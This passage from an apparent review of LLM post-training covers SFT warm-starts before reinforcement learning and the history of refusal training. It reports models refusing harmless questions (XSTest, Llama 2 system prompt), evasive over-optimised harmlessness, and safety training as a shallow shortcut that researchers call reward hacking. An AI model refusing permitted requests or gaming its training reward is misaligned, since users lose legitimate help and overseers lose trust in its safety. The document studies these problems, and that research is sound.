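Stiennon and colleagues also used the supervised model as the reference model for the KL penalty. A warm-start therefore affects training in two ways, because the policy starts at the supervised model and the penalty then discourages it from moving away. Removing the warm-start normally changes both the starting point and the reference model. This may partly explain the difference in copying in the 2019 experiment. If the penalty in the warm-started run measured distance from a model that had learned to paraphrase, it would have discouraged copying.

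Ouyang and colleagues kept this arrangement and made SFT the first stage of the InstructGPT recipe, from which most later developers inherited it.

### LIMA and the format hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis as a general account of what SFT does. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when talking to people. They reasoned that, if so, a small set of examples should be enough.

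"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Stack Exchange and wikiHow supplied 600 of the examples, 150 were stories from Reddit, 50 came from an existing collection of tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. They chose varied prompts but kept all the responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

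Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better responses improved the results, but simply adding examples did not.

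This is good evidence that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can greatly improve how a model handles open-ended requests. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because people were choosing between whole responses. A model can win such a comparison through a pleasant style even if the other model knows more, so the test isn't well suited to showing whether SFT adds capabilities.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested capabilities more directly by comparing two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one fine-tuned on the LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples gave much better results on grade-school mathematics and multi-step questions. SFT can therefore teach more than an assistant's manner. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that worked mathematics problems also teach the format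 of writing out the steps, and this experiment doesn't separate the examples' format from their content.

Later authors have taken different lessons from LIMA. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents it as a case where a few good examples are more useful than many poor ones, and recommends the approach for generalization and efficiency. Reinforcement learning researchers tend to cite it for its claim about format. But LIMA had no reinforcement learning stage, so it offers no direct evidence about what SFT contributes to one.

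### R1 and the return of the warm-start

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the supervised stage, using only reinforcement learning with a program checking the answers. The model learned to solve difficult mathematics problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek restored a short round of SFT on readable examples of worked reasoning. Readability was the most distinctive reason, though the company also wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of training.

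Other researchers soon attributed various purposes to this cold start. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, summarize DeepSeek as holding that the cold start is necessary for the reinforcement learning that follows. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, cite the R1 and InstructGPT papers for the claim that a warm-start makes reinforcement learning more sample-efficient by starting the policy where rewards are higher. The strongest claim, that the cold start is necessary, is hard to accept because R1-Zero learned to reason without one, although people could not comfortably follow its reasoning.

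Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title became a popular summary of the difference between the two stages. From the same starting point, they continued training with either SFT or reinforcement learning, then tested the model on changed versions of two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model navigated city streets, giving compass directions in training and using "left" and "right" in the test.

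| Task under the new rules | Start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The title doesn't mention that training started from a model that had already been through SFT, so the paper compares ways to continue training after a warm-start. Chu and colleagues say SFT is still necessary because it stabilizes the format of the model's output so that reinforcement learning can work. They cite LIMA for the idea of SFT as a "format teacher".

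The navigation results also suggest that SFT can teach format too well. A model that has learned to give answers such as "northeast" regardless of the instructions will fail almost every step when the only permitted answers are "left" and "right", even if its spatial reasoning is intact. Some of the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may therefore reflect a fixed answer format rather than a loss of spatial reasoning.

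Later work has qualified this contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which SFT on worked reasoning with varied prompts generalized better than reinforcement learning. How much SFT memorizes seems to depend on the examples as well as the method.

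### Teaching the format with wrong answers

If SFT before reinforcement learning mainly teaches format, examples with the right format and the wrong content should work nearly as well as correct ones. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. They collected mistakes that a model had made, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. They then inserted mistakes of these kinds into correct solutions and carried each error through to the end.

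As expected, accuracy with SFT alone (at least one correct answer in two attempts) fell from 43.6% after training on correct solutions to 13.8% after training on only corrupted ones. But after reinforcement learning, all these models reached about 60%, whatever share of their examples had been wrong. Reinforcement learning without SFT reached 35%.

In a more extreme version, the examples contained no real mathematics. Each one asked for a sum, gave a single line of working between the usual markers, and stated a false answer, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Eight such examples followed by reinforcement learning gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions.

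These experiments support the format account better than LIMA did, because they hold the format fixed while corrupting the content. The advantage of the eight false sums over correct solutions is less certain. Eight examples of the same kind with true sums led to only 60.9%, and it's hard to see why false sums should raise the score eight points more than true ones, so some of the difference is probably chance. The problems were also easy enough for the model to discover the methods through reinforcement learning alone. A model facing problems far beyond its ability might need correct examples.

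### When every sample fails

That possibility is the basis of the more recent explanation, which depends on the learning signal that GRPO and similar methods calculate by comparing each response with the rest of its group:

signal for a response = (its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If every response in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the signals are zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the responses, despite the time spent generating them. The same happens if every response is right.

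If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its n attempts are independent, then

chance that all fail = (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that all succeed = pⁿ

For groups of 16 responses, this gives:

| Success rate | All fail | All succeed | Group gives a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | about 0% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | about 0% | 14.9% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | about 0% | 56.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | about 0% | 97.2% |
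| 0.95 | about 0% | 44.0% | 56.0% |

Users would barely notice a warm-start that raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.01, but it makes a useful group about nine times as likely. Larger groups can substitute for a warm-start, but they require much more sampling. At a success rate of 0.001, the model would need to write 693 responses to have an even chance of at least one success.

Ibarz and colleagues had nearly the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where comparing one aimless clip with another taught the system little. It was much less of a problem for InstructGPT, because a learned reward model gives slightly different scores to different bad responses. There is nearly always something to learn from, even if the scores aren't very reliable. The concern returned when developers adopted right-or-wrong rewards.

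The format account and this one also partly overlap. A checking program often looks for the answer in a set place, and a model that puts a correct answer elsewhere gets no reward. Teaching the model the format then raises its success rate without teaching it any mathematics, and eight false sums may be enough to teach the format. The two accounts differ over questions that the model can't solve in any format, because the examples would then have to contain solutions that it would not have found.

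### Three tests that disagree

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on models that search the web and use tools over many steps. About half of the papers it covers skipped the warm-start for simplicity. The others reported more stable early training and faster learning. In one of these projects, WebSailor, successes were extremely rare at first, and the warm-started model ended up far ahead of one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The review lists the best length for a warm-start as an open question.

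Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, designed a warm-start for questions on which every sample fails. They were training a 31-billion-parameter model at JPMorganChase to turn questions into database queries. They had the model attempt each training question 16 times. When all 16 attempts failed, they showed the model the correct query, asked it to write reasoning that led to that query, and kept the result only if its final query returned the right data. For easier questions, they used the model's own correct solutions.

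| Training | Correct at the first attempt | At least one correct in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| SFT only | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 81.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve, but helped it solve hardly any new ones. The warm-start did help it solve new questions, and on databases it had not trained on, which fits the explanation well. The finished model benefited much less, though. On a test of 1,534 questions, the warm-start added about 73 that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts, but only about 10 that it answered correctly on the first attempt. A difference of 10 questions could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

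*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports no such benefit. Its system searches, records facts and then answers the question, and it has to write each action in a strict format that a program can read. The warm-start used 600 of the model's own successful attempts. Average accuracy was 34.9% before any training and 32.3% after the warm-start. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.5%, compared with 51.2% without the warm-start. The paper calls the final results comparable in its main text but acknowledges in an appendix that the warm-started model did slightly worse.

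The warm-start did make training more stable. Without it, the model occasionally collapsed into garbled actions that the program couldn't execute, which never happened in the warm-started runs. The result is compatible with Kakkar and colleagues' finding because the two warm-starts had different contents. This model already succeeded about a third of the time, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. Its own successful attempts could reinforce the format, but they contained no solutions it couldn't already produce.

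Zeng and colleagues obtained the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that first successes are what matter. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, starting from three versions of it. These were the original model, one trained to imitate how a much larger expert model handled the training tasks, and one trained on its own attempts after the expert had explained each mistake and supplied a better action.

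Imitating the expert led to higher rewards during training than the original model got, as a warm-start is supposed to do. But on new tasks, the resulting model was no better than the one trained without a warm-start. The model that had learned from explanations of its mistakes finished about five percentage points ahead of both, and it matched the best result from the original starting point after only about 60 of the 300 training steps.

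Zeng and colleagues suggest that the imitating model picked up habits specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. That would explain the pattern, but they tested only one model on one set of tasks. Their result does show that more reward early in training is not enough to establish that a warm-start has worked. Imitation failed more visibly in a separate shopping test without reinforcement learning. Small models that had copied the expert learned how it searched but not when it stopped, so they kept searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything.

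### When a good SFT score is a bad sign

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the best test score. Kang and colleagues examined this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and testing them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama 3, scores after SFT explained 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning (R² = 0.43), which makes them useful but unreliable for choosing a starting model.

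Some of the failures were systematic. Training on the shortest worked solutions raised SFT scores quickly, but the models then gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on solutions of varied length. Eight passes over the same examples gave better SFT scores than two passes but worse final results. For one Qwen model, SFT raised the score substantially, but reinforcement learning then produced a worse result than it did without SFT.

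One possible reason is that GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong responses. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest scores 50%, but every group is all right or all wrong, so GRPO gets no training signal from it. A model that solves each question 30% of the time scores only 30%, but 99.7% of its groups of 16 contain at least one success, and almost all of them contain failures too. The second model is the better starting point, although choosing by score would favor the first.

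Kang and colleagues found two measures that predicted a model's performance after reinforcement learning better than its SFT score did. One was the share of questions the model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The other was its loss on worked solutions it had not trained on. When that loss rose during SFT, the model tended to gain less from reinforcement learning. Predicting from these measures instead of the SFT score improved R² by up to 0.5.

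Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, but nearly all the models that had trained on full solutions, good or corrupted, finished close to 60% accuracy. With so little variation in the outcome, even a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

The finding about held-out loss differs from earlier experience. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept training InstructGPT long after this loss had stopped improving. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes, found that the loss didn't track the quality of its responses, and chose among saved versions by hand. LIMA had no later training stage, so it didn't matter how much it could still learn. InstructGPT did go on to reinforcement learning, but with a learned reward model that could give different scores to two poor responses. When the next stage needs a mixture of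 right and wrong answers, a model whose responses vary too little is at a disadvantage. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* similarly reports that versions saved early in SFT make better starting points than later ones.

According to Kang and colleagues, separate teams in industry often run SFT and reinforcement learning, and each tries to improve its own scores. The SFT team is then still building the best baseline it can, while the reinforcement learning team needs a model with more left to learn.

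## Refusal training: from avoiding offensive text to limiting the harm of an answer

Developers use example responses, comparisons and reinforcement learning to teach a model to decline requests, as they do in the rest of post-training. They have given four purposes for refusal training. In 2020 researchers wanted to keep chatbots from producing offensive text. By the end of 2021 they also wanted to keep assistants from helping people who mean harm. From late 2022 some wanted a model to explain its objections, which led to the idea that refusals express values the model holds. Since 2023 developers have also described refusals as one layer of protection alongside classifiers and monitoring.

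The later purposes mostly added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them, but the old and new purposes call for different behaviour. For example, a chatbot can avoid offensive text by changing the subject, but that doesn't work for a model that is supposed to explain its objections.

### Changing the subject

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) worked on Facebook chatbots that had picked up insults and prejudices from the Reddit conversations they learned from. The usual safeguard was a separate classifier that checked each message and substituted a stock reply when it found something offensive. To train this behaviour into the chatbot itself, Xu and colleagues ran a classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with an offer to talk about something else. In one example,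 the new reply to "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops.

They gave several reasons for doing without the separate classifier. It takes extra computation, makes an open model harder to share, and gives no protection if a user removes it. They also thought that a chatbot should eventually understand that what it is saying is unsafe.

Their system could also avoid whole topics, including politics, religion, drugs and medical advice. They included medical advice because bad advice can be dangerous, which is a concern about consequences rather than offensive words. But the system again responded with a stock reply. They recognised the drawback of overdoing this, since a chatbot that always says it doesn't know how to respond is inoffensive "but far from engaging".

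### Two purposes in one word

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their criteria for "harmless" included not being offensive or discriminatory, politely refusing to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and taking care with sensitive advice. Avoiding offence concerns the text itself, while refusing dangerous help concerns what a reader might do with it, so polite, accurate instructions can be more dangerous than an insult.

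The same researchers noticed that models with no training in refusal often avoided harmful behaviour when given a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful AI. None of the conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request. The researchers attributed the models' behaviour to the "personality" that the prompt gave the AI, which was an early hint that refusals might follow from a character instead of a rule.

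In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models to avoid both offensive text and help with harmful goals. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into using toxic language or helping with a harmful goal, such as robbing a bank. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two responses, and the researchers mostly let them decide what "harmful" meant. Workers made about 44,000 of these comparisons and about 118,000 others in which they chose the more helpful response. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both could learn both.

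Later researchers kept the two purposes together. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used an AI judge whose instructions closely follow Askell and colleagues' definition. The judge considers whether a response is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives careless advice. It then answers a single yes-or-no question about harm, so a "yes" doesn't show which problem it found.

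### Evasive answers

Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought a model could probably get a very good harmlessness score by giving a response such as "I can't answer that". This only requires recognising harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

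The way they collected comparisons made this worse. Workers always chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but little about how to handle a harmful request well. The researchers wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it, like a "hostage negotiator". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. They planned to have workers choose the best response instead of the worst in future data collection.

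If the purpose of refusing is to withhold help from someone planning a robbery, a bare refusal works as well as one with a long explanation. It fails only if the model should also be useful to the person or change their mind.

Eight months later, another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), made this broader aim explicit by listing the elimination of evasive responses among its four motives. The others were to have AI help supervise AI, to make the principles behind a model's behaviour visible, and to avoid collecting new human labels whenever those principles changed. Bai and colleagues said their earlier models were evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. They treated evasiveness as a problem because it made a model less transparent and less helpful, though they allowed in a footnote that it could be a virtue in some contexts, citing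 Xu and colleagues, the Facebook researchers who had deliberately trained a chatbot to be evasive.

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions. An AI then compares pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices replace human harmlessness labels in training the reward model. People still provide the helpfulness labels. The resulting assistant should still decline unethical requests, but it should always engage with them and explain why it declines.

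Crowdworkers rated these models less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. But the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The researchers acknowledged that this instruction narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between two older models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness as well. The comparison therefore shows that the new method served the new purpose better, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method served the old purpose.

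The paper gives practical reasons for having a model explain its objections, although such a model can seem to be expressing values. Explanations make the model more transparent and keep it useful to the user. They also make it easier to keep testing the model for harmful behaviour, because testers learn little from a model that refuses everything.

### Refusing harmless requests

By 2023 users were complaining that some models refused ordinary questions. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" They added 200 unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They classified the responses by hand. The table shows how often each model refused a safe question. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

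| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

GPT-4 had the best balance, since it also refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. Mistral 7B answered nearly every safe question, but without its safety instructions it complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

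Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions whose context made them safe, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It usually identified the question as being about a game but still refused. These refusals neither prevented offensive text nor withheld help from anyone dangerous.

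The pattern of answers supports the explanation that the models were reacting to particular words, although the researchers did not examine the training data. The table also shows that training was only partly responsible for the refusals, since removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38% to 14%. Meta stopped recommending that prompt after criticism that included an early version of this work.

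### The first few words

Refusal training may teach a model only to recognise dangerous requests and open with an apology, rather than to avoid writing dangerous text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this was closer to the truth for the models they studied.

The researchers compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the pretrained models they were built from. Given harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made the pretrained models begin their responses with similar words. The share of harmful responses fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the opening, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The pretrained models had received no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text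 that a writer who begins by refusing rarely goes on to comply.

The researchers also measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its pretrained original, word by word, over a set of harmful answers. The divergence was concentrated in the first few words, so safety training had mainly changed how a response began and had much less effect on the model's later predictions.

The usual training process would not have corrected this. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, so SFT contains almost no examples of a response that starts badly and then recovers. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the responses the model writes, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training can almost never penalize what might have followed a different opening. Qi and colleagues described this as a shortcut, or a form of reward hacking. Bai and colleagues had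 suspected something similar in 2022, when they wrote that a good harmlessness score required little more than classifying requests.

Training on comparisons does not necessarily have this limitation. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly standard DPO and a staged form of training each suppressed the words of unsafe responses. The total effect was about three times as large under the staged method. The difference extended well beyond the opening of the response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens (words or pieces of words), the average effect was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under the staged method.

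### Teaching the rules themselves

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) offered another explanation for both harmful answers and needless refusals. Earlier models had to answer without first reasoning through difficult cases. They also had to infer the rules from many labelled examples, because developers had used their written policies only to produce the labels.

The new method taught reasoning models the policies directly. OpenAI started with a model trained only for helpfulness, gave it prompts with the relevant policies, and recorded its reasoning and answers. It then removed the policies and used SFT to train the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that the model learned to recall the policies and reason about them without being shown them. After that, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policies.

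OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o both at declining harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. It measured the second ability with XSTest. Over-refusal had thus become part of the test of whether safety training worked. OpenAI also said that the method let it define finer boundaries between compliance, refusal and "safe completion". It named its next method after the last of these.

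Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied smaller open models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) that learned from the policy-based reasoning of other models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt, the students often gave safe answers to requests they had failed on in a single attempt.

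The unsafe answers also stayed closer to the original model, both in the probabilities of their words and in the network's internal activity. Choosing the answer with internal activity least like that of the original model reduced unsafe answers by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Learning to reason about a policy therefore did not fully replace the original model's behavior. The students were much smaller than OpenAI's models and learned from other teachers, so the result may not apply to o1.

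### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025 OpenAI changed what safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training relies too heavily on guessing what the user intends. A model trained this way decides whether a request is acceptable, then either answers in full or refuses outright. In their example, the reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a differently worded request for the same information. One of those responses must have been a mistake, and which one depends on whether the information was dangerous.

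The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Many questions in biology and computer security are safe to answer in general terms but not in full operational detail. A policy that allows only compliance or refusal must either turn away students and researchers or risk giving too much detail to someone who would misuse it.

OpenAI accordingly changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. Yuan and colleagues considered the old policy appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4, but thought newer reasoning models could handle finer distinctions. By this account, the purpose changed because models had improved,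 not because the earlier approach had been a mistake.

The SFT stage follows deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give general help without restricted details, or decline with a brief reason and suggest alternatives. A judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe examples from the training data.

The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where each response receives two scores between 0 and 1:

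reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score can be high if the response does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. A well-written refusal can therefore receive a good reward, unlike a bare "I can't help with that", which receives little.

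### A question about cleaning products

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners they must never mix. A good answer would include a warning not to mix bleach with ammonia or with acids such as vinegar, because the mixtures give off toxic gas, and advice to leave the room and get fresh air if they notice fumes. The person is asking for ordinary safety advice, but a model that reacts to particular words might treat the question as one about making poison.

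The table compares four possible responses under three simplified schemes, with invented scores. The first scheme rewards any response free of offensive language. The second rewards only the right choice between answering and refusing, so its scores depend on how the developers classified the question. The third uses OpenAI's formula.

| Response | No offensive text | Answer or refuse, question classed as safe | Answer or refuse, question classed as dangerous | Helpfulness × safety |
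|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| "Always read the label" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| The warning and first-aid advice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| The same, plus details the policy forbids | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 × 0 = 0 |

The scheme for avoiding offence can't distinguish between the responses. The second scheme depends entirely on how the question is classified, and if it is classified as safe, the scheme rewards the answer with forbidden details as highly as the good one. Only the product ranks the good answer first and gives the dangerous one no reward. The rules for judging *Constitutional AI* would also rank the bare refusal below the good answer, because they penalize evasiveness when both responses are equally harmless.

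Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores allows a model to trade some safety for helpfulness, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy. A response with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.9 scores 0.9 overall, more than a fully compliant response with a helpfulness score of 0.85. Under a strict rule, the first response would score zero. The gradual penalty lets the model learn how serious a violation is, but it may also encourage small violations that make an answer more useful.

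### GPT-5 and o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method but differed from o3 in many other respects. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users.

According to an AI grader, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, the new method improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on other requests. GPT-5's gain on dual-use requests is therefore better evidence for the method than its gain on malicious requests, which may reflect other differences between the two models.

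People also compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. These human results are especially useful because the AI grader's helpfulness scale favours the new method by design. A bare refusal scores 1 point out of 4 and useful alternatives score 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives will gain almost automatically on malicious requests. In the controlled experiment, it gained more than a full point on them.

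The researchers also examined how harmful the remaining failures were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Failures also became milder in the controlled experiment, but unsafe responses to malicious requests about illegal activity became slightly more common. The researchers thought these extra failures were probably less severe. One would expect this pattern from a reward that tolerates small violations, but they did not test that explanation.

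Intent still matters under the new policy. If a user clearly states a plan to harm someone, the model should refuse even when the information is general enough to give anyone else. The harm of the answer can't fully explain this rule, which preserves the older purpose of not helping people who mean harm.

### The case for a clear refusal

Any alternative or partial answer can reveal something dangerous, while a bare refusal does not. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this risk, though the paper also aims to make models do more than refuse. Its method adjusts the model's internal activity during writing, without retraining, to push the model first towards refusing and then increasingly towards explaining and suggesting something safer.

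They tested the two parts separately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using four sets of harmful requests. "Leakage" is the share of unsafe responses among those that offered an alternative. The last column is leakage multiplied by the share of all responses that offered an alternative.

| Push towards | Responses with an alternative | Leakage | Unsafe alternatives per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
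| Refusal only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 1.3 |
| Alternatives only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 16.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 18.0% | 13.4 |

Beginning with a refusal made the alternatives safer and more common. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that an opening refusal strongly influences what follows. A shallow refusal is a poor substitute for broader safety training, but it may be a useful way to begin an answer.

The last column also supports a stronger argument for stopping at the refusal. Even with both pushes, the model produced about ten times as many unsafe alternatives as with the push towards refusal alone. A developer concerned only with the most dangerous subjects might reasonably accept less helpful responses to avoid that increase.

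Results from a second model weaken the argument somewhat. Without any adjustment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model offered alternatives in 89.8% of its responses, and only 6.1% of those were unsafe. A model can therefore be helpful without a high rate of leakage. Both models are small, and Kwon and colleagues did not test safe-completion training, so the figures can't settle whether OpenAI should have kept a firmer boundary.

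Other researchers still train models to follow explicit boundaries. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that short, formulaic refusals can restore refusal behaviour in reasoning models but sometimes substantially weaken their reasoning. Its own method is meant to teach a model to refuse particular requests within a subject, rather than treat the whole subject as dangerous.

### What refusals are for in 2026

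Laboratories now publish long documents about how their models should behave, and these combine several purposes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) described harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. It said its models should follow instructions except those in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". Refusal is thus one of two ways to prevent harm rather than a goal in itself.

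The specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written rules, gives more weight to the downsides of refusing. A model should not assume that an unhelpful response is safe. It should weigh the likelihood, severity and reversibility of harm, and the number of people affected, against the educational, creative, economic and emotional value of answering. It also should not withhold freely available information merely because of the topic. The question about cleaning products should get a full answer under these rules.

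Anthropic gives more weight to values. It published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and says its post-training aims to give Claude the values described there. Anthropic hopes Claude will hold those values as its own, and the constitution allows Claude to decline unethical tasks as a conscientious objector. Expressing values is the hardest purpose to confirm from a refusal alone, because a model that has learned only to open with an apology may produce the same words as one whose training has affected everything it writes.

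The constitution also says that excessive caution has real downsides and that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 similarly said that training made bad behaviour harder to elicit but still possible, so developers should also monitor for abuse. Xu and colleagues had hoped in 2020 that training would make a separate classifier unnecessary, but in the later view developers need both.

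As with reward model ensembles, a second layer helps only if it makes different mistakes. For example, a model might answer 5% of dangerous requests and a classifier might miss 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both, but if the classifier misses every request that the model wrongly answers, 5% still do.

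## Preference training as a whole: from learning goals to shaping an assistant

The techniques in the previous sections are part of training on human preferences, which most researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its stated purpose has also changed. In 2017 researchers wanted to give machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people increasingly described RLHF as the way to give an assistant a pleasant and useful manner. Some of its developers had also hoped it would lead to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, and in 2023 they argued with critics about whether it had helped.

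### The aims from 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward. A rough formula could lead to reward hacking. They linked this problem to wider concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values, and thought that if we could communicate our real objectives, it would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

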